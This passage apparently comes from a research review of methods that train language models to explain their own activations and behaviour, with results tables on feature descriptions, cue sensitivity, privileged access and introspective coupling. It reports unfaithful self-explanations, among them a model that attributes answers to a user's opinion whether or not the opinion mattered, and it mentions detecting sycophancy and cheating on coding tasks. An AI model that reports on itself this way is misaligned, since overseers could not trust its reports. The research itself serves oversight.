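Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to judge such claims about themselves. The model takes one of its own conversations and one claim as input, and answers yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from investigations it had run on itself. Both models improved substantially on new WildChat conversations and on simulated conversations from an automated tool for testing risky behaviour. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had no training for the task.

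The models also got better at judging whether a cue had changed their answer, although they had not trained on cues. One test used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added as the cue. The other used MMLU questions with cues such as a professor's suggested answer. In every case the model had given the answer the cue suggested, and it was asked whether removing the cue would change that answer. The table gives the percentage of "yes" responses when the cue had changed the answer and, after the slash, when it had not.

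| Predictor | Reddit opinions | MMLU cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82 / 9 | 83 / 53 |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67 / 12 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0 / 0 | 19 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11 / 0 | 45 / 1 |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32 / 3 | 62 / 3 |

The trained 8B model is good at recognising when a user's opinion mattered, but on MMLU it says the cue mattered in about half the cases where it made no difference. The larger model still answers yes too rarely, although its AUROC is better than these rates suggest. Untrained Qwen3-8B almost always answers yes here, but it almost always answered "unchanged" in Li and colleagues' test. An untrained model's answer seems to depend more on the form of the question than on what the hint did.

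Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical claims, once about Qwen and once about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-explanation with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model needs more data to use any knowledge of itself when the behaviour is so varied. The results may also differ because Li and colleagues' explainer has to name the target's answer to an exam question, which is easier for a copy of the target, while Karvonen and colleagues' explainer only has to judge a yes-or-no claim about a visible conversation.

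They compare their result with an earlier null result in *Looking Inward* (2024). Models in that study learned to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway an answer. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The null result applies only to this task. On questions about short answers, such as the second character of a reply, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%.

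*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes CHIVE-style questions in a larger training programme for Qwen3.6-27B. The model gives a probability that a behaviour will occur after an edit, and its reward falls as the squared difference between this probability and the measured rate grows, which encourages good calibration. On five tests of spotting unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. Most of these tests concern what the model did in a given conversation, so the scores don't directly contradict the null result on the effects of edits.

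### Asking why instead of whether

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can state a yes-or-no claim about an edit can also test it by making the edit. An open-ended answer to "why did you do that?" would be more useful because it could name a cause the user hadn't thought of. They therefore also trained both models to write up the findings of an investigation, including the causes and the experiments that support them.

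This worked less well. The 397B model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had changed its answer rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%. The 8B model didn't improve. On the Reddit posts, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of cases where it hadn't. It had learned to give the kind of explanation people expect from an honest model, but not to tell when that explanation was true.

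For the open-ended conversations, Karvonen and colleagues used a measure called counterfactual simulatability. Another model, the simulator, reads the conversation and the explanation and predicts what various edits would do. A good explanation should make these predictions more accurate than the conversation alone does. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong. The measure can also miss the value of a correct explanation, since a weak simulator may fail to use it and a strong one may already predict well without it.

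In *Counterfactual simulation training for chain-of-thought faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) address the same problem in the chain of thought by training a model to acknowledge a planted cue in its reasoning only when the cue affected the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this training improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

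## How far the explanations carry over to new queries

Hase and Potts' results suggest that success on one kind of query may not extend to another. For a trained explainer, a "new query" can mean four things.

| What is new | Example | Tests on explainers trained on tool results |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A feature left out of the training set | Yes, for all three tools |
| The kind of vector | A raw activation, after training on features only | Yes, for descriptions |
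| The dataset | A cue in a Reddit post, after training on other conversations | A few, mostly by other groups |
| The type of question | A patching question, after training on descriptions only | None by Li and colleagues |

Most of the scores so far are for items that were not in the training data. Li and colleagues tested their explainers on new features from the same dictionaries, new facts from the same collection, and new exam questions with the same hint wording as in training. An explainer could pass these tests by learning regularities that hold only in that dataset, though not just by memorising answers.

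### From features to raw activations

Li and colleagues trained the explainer for feature descriptions only on sparse autoencoder features, then gave it two other kinds of vector. The first was the raw activation *h*(ℓ, t)(*x*) from passages of web text. The second was the difference between two activations, *h*(ℓ, t)(*x*) − *h*(ℓ, t)(*x′*), for a pair of CounterFact prompts *x* and *x′*, such as the Paris and Rome sentences.

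There is some reason to expect an explainer trained on features to work on raw activations, since a raw activation is roughly a mixture of features like those in the training set. The activation at "Paris" might combine a feature for city names with one for France. Subtracting the activation at "Rome" would cancel the city feature and leave something like "France minus Italy". The explainer has seen directions for France and Italy, but probably few that mean one country minus another.

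Neither kind of vector has a reference label, so the only score for its description comes from a simulator. A description with a good score identifies text with similar activations but may still leave out much of what the activation contains.

| Source of the description | Features | Raw activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
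| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The trained explainer beats both baselines on vectors it never trained on. However, its lead over SelfIE on raw activations is only 6.4 points, or 15%, compared with 24% on features and 52% on activation differences. Llama can evidently describe raw activations fairly well before any training. The comparison again favours SelfIE because it had five attempts. The LoRA version scored slightly higher than the fully fine-tuned one, with 50.6 on raw activations and 34.0 on differences, so the transfer doesn't depend on updating all the weights.

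The explainer scores higher on raw activations than on the features it was trained to explain, but so do both baselines. Raw activations probably get higher scores on this measure whatever the method. Good results on held-out features also don't guarantee transfer to raw activations. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same Llama features, scored 40.6 on held-out features, better than both baselines, but only 21.1 on raw activations, about half SelfIE's score.

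### How many examples the explainer needs

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on smaller sets of features. They describe self-explanation as about a hundred times more sample-efficient than the nearest-neighbour baseline, because it achieves comparable results with 0.8% of the training data (1,024 features per layer). They report the scores at this size as percentages of the final scores, so readers must convert them to absolute scores to check the claim.

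| Measure | Final score | Share reached with 0.8% | Score with 0.8% | Nearest neighbour, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score, features | 76.2 | 71% | 54.1 | 58.5 |
| Simulator score, features | 45.1 | 80% | 36.1 | 33.7 |
| Simulator score, raw activations | 49.7 | 89% | 44.2 | 38.9 |
| Simulator score, differences | 32.0 | 81% | 25.9 | 18.5 |

On all three simulator measures, the explainer with 0.8% of the data beats the nearest-neighbour method with all of it, so the hundredfold claim if anything understates the difference there. On the judge score, the explainer is still 4.4 points behind with that amount, so it needs more data to catch up.

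The nearest-neighbour method is a weak baseline, since untrained SelfIE scores higher on all three simulator measures without using any labels. On these measures, the explainer trained on 0.8% of the data scores 0.3 points lower than SelfIE on features, 0.9 higher on raw activations and 4.9 higher on differences. Its judge score is 14 points higher. The judge score rises sharply while the simulator score for the same features does not, which suggests that the first training examples mostly teach the explainer to write in the style of Neuronpedia labels. After training on them, the explainer also gives one answer where SelfIE needed five attempts.

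With the same 1,024 features per layer, the nearest-neighbour method has a judge score of about 32 and Qwen3-8B about 25. Qwen's lower score with so few examples may be due mostly to the projection matrix it also has to learn for each layer, rather than to the information it has about Llama. Each matrix starts out random and has 16.8 million entries, which Qwen has to learn from the same 1,024 examples.

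According to the abstract, explainers generalise after training on "only tens of thousands of example explanations". For feature descriptions, this matches the small training set, where 1,024 features from each of 31 labelled layers make 31,744 examples. The headline judge score of 76.2, however, comes from the full training set of about four million. (An appendix gives 131,000 as the total across layers, but 32 times the activation length of 4,096 is 131,072 for each layer, which also fits the 0.8% figure for the small set's share of the full one.) The other two tasks used training sets of roughly the size the abstract mentions, with 13,454 examples for patching Llama and 12,642 for the hints.

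The difference matters most for a model that has no public labels. Someone could plausibly produce 32,000 labels for it, but producing four million would be a large project.

### New layers and new neurons

An explainer would save more work if it could describe features from layers it wasn't trained on. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the generated tokens stayed the same, which gives some hope that this could work. They suggest that features from different layers may occupy roughly similar spaces. But the explainer was trained on every labelled layer, so the test doesn't show how well it would describe features from a layer left out of training.

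The explainer may also ignore the stated layer because it can infer the layer from the vector, much as Llama learned to do in the patching task. The test lacks a control. Many labels begin with stock phrases such as "references to", so even descriptions of unrelated features would share some tokens. Swapping in a different vector would show how much of this overlap to expect.

The nearest-neighbour method gives mixed evidence on whether the layers share a space. It does better on Llama when it searches all layers than when it searches only the same layer, as one would expect if they do. But on Gemma-2-9B the judge scores are 32.4 for all layers and 33.1 for the same layer, a difference within the margin of error.

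Generalising to new queries is much harder for an explainer that receives only the name of a component. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report their own internal values without any inserted vector. The models read a text and then had to give the activity of, for example, neuron N10.24 at the token "hello". Models trained on even-numbered layers failed on odd-numbered layers, and models trained on up to 100 neurons in one layer failed on 100 others. They did generalise to new token positions and, to some extent, to texts longer than those in training.

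The contrast with Li and colleagues' results makes sense, because an inserted feature vector contains information about the feature, and similar vectors often have similar meanings. A name like N10.24 contains no information about what the neuron does, so a model can't work out an unseen neuron from its name. Tang and colleagues suggest identifying components by a vector as a possible remedy.

Tang and colleagues also show that a model can pass a test on new texts without reading the neuron activity it reports. They replaced the neuron's activity with a random value while the model processed the text. A model that reads the neuron should report the new value. After ordinary supervised training, the reports correlated well with natural activity but often failed to follow the random values, especially for neurons in late layers and tokens far from the question. The models had apparently learned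 to predict the activity from the text, which Tang and colleagues call "causal bypass".

Their remedy was to include overwritten values in the training data. This made the reports follow the neuron much more closely, especially on text unlike the English web pages used for training, such as Bengali. But it did not solve the problem of new components. When Tang and colleagues referred to autoencoder features by their Neuronpedia descriptions, the models could predict the natural activity of unseen features but not activity the researchers had imposed. A feature's description and a text are often enough to guess whether the feature is active, so a model can score well on unseen features through reading comprehension alone.

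Li and colleagues' patching explainers have a similar weakness, since they kept most of their score without the activation. A high score on new patching questions therefore doesn't show that an explainer has learned to read new activations.

### New datasets

Li and colleagues drew the questions for each of the two intervention tasks from a single source. Their results therefore don't show whether the patching explainer would work on ordinary prose, or whether the hint explainer would recognise the influence of a professor's opinion.

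Other groups' tests of this kind of transfer had mixed results. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, training on real conversations carried over only partly to planted cues. The simplest adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained on Wikipedia topics helped with autoencoder features in Llama but not in Gemma.

### New types of question

Li and colleagues train a separate explainer for each of the three tasks and never test an explainer on a task it wasn't trained for, so their results don't show whether an explainer that can describe features can also predict the result of a patch. In the section "Generalization Across Tasks", they test whether the advantage of self-explanation also appears in patching and input ablation.

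In her essay, Li lists generalisation to new queries as an open problem and calls it critical to the success of trained explainers. It would be most useful where running the tool is too expensive or impossible, because those questions would have no training answers. She hopes models will combine skills they learned separately, perhaps by reasoning in several steps. For example, an explainer might recognise that an inserted activation represents Rome, recall that the prompt asks for a country, and conclude that the output will change to "Italy". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar conjecture in *Position* but don't test it. They compare training a model to be consistent with its own descriptions to instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions in formats they have never seen.

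Better training won't remove one limit on combining skills in this way. An explainer could correctly describe the texts that activate every feature and still lack the information it needs to predict an intervention, as the "trade war" feature showed.

In the closest 2026 experiment, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*) asked models several types of question about their own behaviour, including whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, how likely the change is, and which part of the prompt would matter most if removed. They got the correct answers by running the model, often on both an original and an edited prompt, which extends input ablation.

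The comparison between question types measures how much a model improves on a simple predictor that always gives the most common answer or the average value. Without this baseline, a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could look 95% accurate by always predicting that its answer won't change.

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one type of question at a time and tested it on the others. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for accurate answers that it writes itself. Training on one type often improved the others, though unevenly. After supervised fine-tuning on the same data, performance collapsed on types of question outside the training data, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Li and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning, so this is a reason to doubt that their explainers would transfer without a change of method. The evidence is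 indirect, because none of Zeng and colleagues' questions involve features or patched activations.

Reinforcement learning doesn't make transfer reliable either. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues used it to train models to predict how an edit early in a long conversation would change a judge's rating of their later behaviour. The training improved Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the set of shorter questions but made Qwen3-8B worse.

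*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a different kind of transfer, between making decisions and describing them. Models learn to decide well long before their reports become faithful, and then the reports improve sharply. The paper claims only "at least some degree of cross-task transfer". If explainers for other tasks learn the same way, a test early in training could miss an ability that appears later.

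## Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

Most of the explainers so far started as copies of the target, which Li and colleagues expected to be an advantage. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. To test this, one keeps the target M and the training data fixed and changes only the explainer:

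advantage = score of a copy of M explaining M − score of another model explaining M

The comparison uses two explainers, a copy of the target model and a different model, trained on the same question-answer pairs and scored on the same test. The copy could still score higher just because it is more capable, so the other model should be at least as capable, or each model should explain both itself and the other.

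In her essay, Li sets a stricter condition, which is that the other model should have equal resources for training and answering, as well as access to the target's inputs and outputs. Otherwise the target could do well by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and describing the result. An outsider who can run the target could do the same, but in the experiments the other explainer cannot run it.

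### Five models explaining the same features

The most extensive comparison is on feature descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, the previous version, has the same architecture and very similar training, but with less long and multilingual text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Llama-3.1-8B with additional training to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family but is almost nine times as large, and Qwen3-8B comes from another developer. Qwen3-8B and the 70B model receive each vector through a projection matrix. All scores are out of 100.

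| Explainer | Judge score, features | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, raw activations | Simulator score, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy of the target (LoRA) | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
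| Llama-3.1-70B (LoRA), random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (LoRA), pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

Qwen scores 4 to 6 points lower than the copy on features and less than half as high on raw activations. The 70B model with a random projection has the lowest score in every column, so a larger explainer isn't always better. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do.

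Llama-3-8B is an exception to the hypothesis, taken literally, because it is a different model but ties with the copy on all four measures. The differences are between 0.4 and 0.8 points, smaller than the standard errors, and each model scores higher on two measures. The two base models outperform the instruct version only on the three simulator scores, by about 2 to 3 points. The instruct version has the highest judge score, although Li and colleagues write that the base models consistently outperform it.

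The trained copy is only nearly the same model as the target, because its weights have changed. One could argue that Llama-3-8B is also nearly the same model. If being similar to the target is enough, then being the target itself may not add anything.

### Special access or similar vectors

The copy may do well because a model has access to something about its own computation that no other model has. If so, the copy should do better than even a closely related model. Another possibility is that any model can read vectors that resemble its own. Then a closely related model should do as well as the copy, and an unrelated model should improve once someone translates the vectors for it.

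Li and colleagues measured how similar each explainer's activations are to the target's in two ways. The first takes the inner product of the two models' activations at the same layer and token of the same text. The second takes a feature direction *v* from the target and checks whether it is active on the same tokens in both models:

similarity = average over features *v* of corr(⟨*h*ₑ, *v*⟩, ⟨*h*ₘ, *v*⟩)

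Here *h*ₑ and *h*ₘ are the explainer's and the target's activations, and the correlation is computed over the tokens of texts on which *v* is most active. For example, if *v* stands for city names in the target and is also active on "Tokyo" and "Paris" in the explainer, the correlation is high.

| Explainer | Feature-pattern similarity | Inner-product similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 97% |
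| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 54% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The four models rank in the same order here as they do by their scores on raw activations and activation differences. The rankings match less closely on held-out features, because the 70B model has a better simulator score than the two smaller models in its family. Four models are a small sample for a correlation, and they also differ in size and training.

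Qwen's near-zero similarity is what one would expect from any two separately trained models, since they can use different directions for the same property. The figure for the 70B model, by contrast, comes from vectors that a fitted projection has translated.

The 70B model provides the better test because its two versions differ only in how the projection is initialized. With the pre-trained projection, the gap to the LoRA copy for features shrinks by 84% on the judge score and 93% on the simulator score. It shrinks by 56% for raw activations and 39% for differences. The explainer has no more access to itself than before, so the gain must come from receiving vectors it can read. The remaining gap may come from special access, or from imperfect translation, since the similarity is only 54%.

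This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of alignment. LoRA makes only low-rank updates to the projection matrix, so a matrix that starts out random stays mostly random. Li and colleagues updated all of Qwen's weights, so its projection could change completely, which may be why Qwen beats the much larger model with the random projection. The pre-trained projection also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it on web text with activations from both models. The copy needs no such data because its vectors already match.

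The paper's main text says Qwen3-8B has a projection because its vectors differ in size from the target's, but an appendix lists 4,096 for both. A projection still makes sense, but size can't be the reason for it. Li and colleagues report no result for Qwen with a pre-trained projection, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's deficit comes from translating the target's vectors.

Having to learn this translation may also explain why Qwen's simulator score on features is only about 10 with the small training set. Li likewise expects a model to need less data to explain itself because it can skip this step. But a closely related model, such as Llama-3-8B, could skip most of it too, and the experiments with smaller training sets did not include that model.

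Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Gemma-2-9B as the target, using only the judge score.

| Explainer for Gemma-2-9B | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Copy of the target | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 33.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 32.4 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 24.1 |

Both Gemma models explain Gemma-2-9B better than Llama does, and Llama barely improves on looking up the nearest feature. The instruct version of Gemma does best, scoring 13.7 points higher than the copy of Gemma-2-9B itself. Li and colleagues attribute this lead to abilities gained from instruction tuning, so general skill can outweigh a small loss of similarity. The judge compares descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels, and the paper gives no simulator scores for Gemma, so part of the lead may also come from wording.

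Close relatives of the target clearly describe its features better than unrelated models do, but there is no evidence that the target describes them better than its close relatives do. This helps someone who doesn't trust the target, since an earlier version of the model may explain the target's features equally well.

### Whether a description adds anything to the input text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses "privileged" in a different sense, for information that someone can get by inspecting the target's activations but not by prompting the target. A model that describes an activation may only be recovering the target's input text and adding its own knowledge.

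They examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no additional training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. The tasks came from earlier work and asked for facts such as the currency of the United States. As a control, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations.

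| Average accuracy over six tasks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The text alone was enough to match or beat both methods. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama that received only this reconstruction also averaged 64%. So these tasks can show that an activation preserves the input, but not that a description reveals anything more about the target.

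They also trained Ministral, a model from Mistral, to read Llama's activations with LIT. Ministral was right about 8% of the time, while Llama was right more than 60% of the time when reading its own activations. The advantage of a model explaining itself was much larger here than on feature descriptions. But Ministral had no separately fitted map between the two models' vectors, so the result again fits the explanation that unfamiliar vectors are hard to read.

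To separate the two models' knowledge in a further experiment, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The describing model had to recover these attributes from the target's activations. In the first version the attributes were typical for the person's name, in the second they were shuffled, and in the third both names and attributes were made up. The table averages accuracy over six attributes.

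| What the two models knew | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target knows typical attributes | 33% | 23% |
| Target knows shuffled attributes | 4% | 12% |
| Target knows made-up people | 0% | 0% |
| Both models know made-up people | 24% | 35% |
| Only the describing model knows them | 27% | 37% |

In the last row, which is the most damaging, the target knew nothing about these people, so a faithful description of its activations should have scored zero. Instead, the describing model scored about as well as it did when the target knew the facts. When the target had learned shuffled attributes, the describing model's answers matched the original, typical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

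The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence, because the target's activations may have contained little accessible information about the made-up people's attributes. Even a linear probe trained on those activations recovered only about 25% of the attributes, though each had at most ten possible values.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same weakness in tests where models report on their own states. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is shown texts sorted into two groups according to its activations, and then sorts new texts. Simple classifiers that received only the embeddings of the input words did as well or better, so the model's accuracy did not require access to those activations, although it had seemed to. When the groups instead depended on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the texts' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always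 choosing the larger group.

Li and colleagues can give a good answer to this objection for their feature explainer. A feature is a direction from the target's dictionary and comes with no input text that the explainer could recover. Without the vector, questions about two features in the same layer would be identical, so the explainer needs the vector to tell them apart. The explainer may still describe what the direction would mean in its own network, but the simulator score compares the description with the feature's activity in the target. This answer does not cover raw activations. An explainer that recovers "Paris" from an activation and writes "mentions of Paris" may get a good simulator score without revealing what the target did with the word.

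Patching explainers keep most of their score even when they don't receive the vector that was patched in. In principle they should need it, because the correct answer comes from a run in which that vector replaced an activation, and the prompt contains neither the vector nor its effect.

### Models predicting their own behaviour

The debate about privileged access began with experiments on models' behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. On questions about short answers, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but note, as Binder and colleagues do, that the model may simply be simulating its own answer. Simulation doesn't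 require the model to represent anything about its internal states.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested models' knowledge of language, for example by asking them whether sentences were grammatical and comparing their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes this as a finding about some smaller models, so it may not hold for larger ones.

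The argument about features reappears here. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, summarises a reply to Binder and colleagues, according to which models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and being the same model gives no additional benefit once one accounts for this resemblance. Lindsey still thinks it reasonable to speak of privileged access, because a model has access to its own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think these results show that it is explicitly aware of its own processing. On this reading, the two explanations for the feature results are closer than they seem, and the disagreement is partly about what "privileged" should mean.

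In a second paper, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, which Singh and colleagues summarise. A model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is sampling temperature. After writing a sentence, a model can often say whether its temperature was high, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the answer follows the style of the sentence, which anyone can read, and not the actual setting. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

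Later tests of self-prediction have given conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour. They then replaced each explanation with one from a third model, which came from a different family but had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, even when the outside explainer was stronger. This is the clearest positive result on behaviour, and it involves no special training. But because every outside explainer came from another family, the test cannot show whether explanations from a closely related model would have helped as much.

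Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer, and found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show this advantage when compared with each other. They conclude that the explainer's general capability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that even Binder and colleagues' control was too weak, because the second model learned from a limited set of examples. It compares a model's statements about itself with a baseline drawn from other models' actual behaviour, and its subtitle calls what models say about themselves "generic".

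### Patching and hint removal

The evidence is more limited for patching and hint removal than for feature descriptions. Li and colleagues compared only two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each explained itself better than the other did. General skill can't explain this, because the more skilled model should have been better at explaining both. But the two models are unrelated, and the comparison didn't include a close relative of either, such as Llama-3-8B. The advantage could therefore come from a model's special access to itself or from its similarity to the model being explained, which in these tasks includes giving the same answers to the same questions.

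For patching, a copy of the target model had a higher exact match without the vector than the other model had with it. The copy's lead therefore supports the narrower claim that a copy predicts the target's normal answers well, but doesn't show that it reads activations better.

Hint removal is closest to the behavioural experiments, since the question contains no vector. The copy has a large lead for Qwen and a smaller one for Llama, but the test's conditions are easier than those in Li's essay. If the other explainer had access to the target, it could run the question once without the hint and get the answer letter, where the copy has most of its advantage on Llama. If it also had the hinted answer, it could tell whether the answer changed. Karvonen and colleagues' null result on more varied edits is another reason to doubt that the copy's advantage is general.

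## Whether explanations follow a model that changes during training

Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed, so their training answers remain correct. A developer who wants a single model to do the work and also explain it would instead run the tools on that model, train it on the results and then deploy it. This training changes the model, so even if it learned the answers perfectly, its explanations could describe how it worked before training.

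In her essay, Li lists three ways to deal with these "constantly shifting" labels. A developer can generate new labels throughout training, generate them only from time to time, or keep the original ones and hope that the model's behaviour doesn't change too much. The first two options require running the tools again, which is the work that trained explainers are supposed to save. Pepper and colleagues' adapters avoid the problem because they don't change the model's weights, but the researchers have shown this only for descriptions of vectors.

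In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis, Andreas and Li test the third option. They find that a model trained on old labels often gives explanations that match its current behaviour better than the behaviour the labels describe. They call this introspective coupling.

### Two scores for the same explanation

In the earlier question about the first US president, Washington is A, Adams is B, and the hint is "B". Suppose training makes the model less likely to follow the hint.

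| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | B | A | Removing the hint would change the answer to A |
| Same model after training | A | A | The answer would remain A |

The training label is the explanation in the first row. If the trained model gives the explanation in the second row instead, that explanation is wrong for the original model but correct for the trained one. Guo and colleagues therefore compute two scores on held-out questions. "Orig" is the share of explanations that are correct for the original model, and "Self" is the share correct for the trained model. Introspective coupling means that Self is higher than Orig. The scores can differ only because of questions like this one, where training has changed the correct explanation.

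Training minimises a sum of two terms:

*L* = explanation loss + λ · average over *x* of KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)

The explanation loss is the usual cross-entropy on the old labels. The second term, the regulariser, penalises the model for changing its ordinary answers. Here *p*₀ and *p* are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to each possible answer *y* to an input *x*, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

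KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*₀(*y*) ln(*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*)), summed over the answers *y*

The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 when the current model gives each 0.5, and 1.76 when it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The penalty's weight, λ, is 1 in the main experiments.

The penalty reduces the drift but doesn't stop it. During training on hints, the share of questions on which the regularised model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, settled at about 86%. Without the penalty, it fell to about 54%.

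### Results on hints, moral judgements and refusals

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks. The first uses 14,042 exam questions with a suggested answer. The second uses 24,966 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The explanation concerns a system prompt, an instruction placed before the post. In the third, the system prompt gives the user a role, such as a sex-education teacher preparing material for adults, and the model must predict whether removing that role would change its decision to refuse a request. The training requests include 14,624 harmless and 8,812 harmful ones.

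Self was higher than Orig on all three tasks. The table covers only the questions where the old and new correct explanations differ.

| Task | Part of the input removed | Explanation fits current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Suggested answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements | System prompt before the post | 82% |
| Refusals | User's role | 63% |

The result for refusals is the weakest, not far above the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two explanations. This task is also harder, because the model has to predict a property of a long free-form reply instead of a single letter. For the moral-judgement task, the main text describes a system prompt that frames the story in the first or third person, but the only prompt in the appendix just tells the model to read the situation and judge the person. It is unclear, then, what sort of influence the model learned to report.

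Self scored about 88% on all held-out hint questions, and Orig scored 78.5%. The original model, prompted with a few examples but not trained, scored only 14% to 18% on the three tasks.

Without the regulariser, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the trained one. The model's behaviour drifted sharply in the first 1,000 training steps, almost entirely in its answers to questions that included the hint. The labels may have caused this drift. Each training example shows the model a question with a hint and teaches it to write the answer it would give without one, so it may learn to ignore hints in its ordinary answers too. The model would then keep reporting that hints influenced its answers after they had stopped doing so. Guo and colleagues do not test this possibility.

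Training did not make the model's behaviour easier to learn to predict, which could have explained the high Self scores. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and the explanations derived from it, the copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, exactly as often as the trained model had explained the original. The trained model also didn't give the same answer every time, since its F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged" were both above 88.

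The effect appeared on the hint task in four other models as well: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

### Signs of a shared computation

Coupling would be easy to understand if the model produced its explanation by working out its current answer and then reporting it, because any change to how it answers would automatically change the explanation. Guo and colleagues use activation patching to look for this process.

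They take two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changes the answer to one but not to the other. They copy an activation from the first question into the second and measure how far this moves the model's answer. They then make the same replacement while the model is explaining itself, and measure how far the explanation moves between "would change" and "would not change". Both measurements use a normalised difference:

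effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The source is the question that supplied the activation, and the target is the question that received it. If the model's score for an answer is 5 on the source, 1 on the target and 3 after patching, the effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left the target's score unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the source's score.

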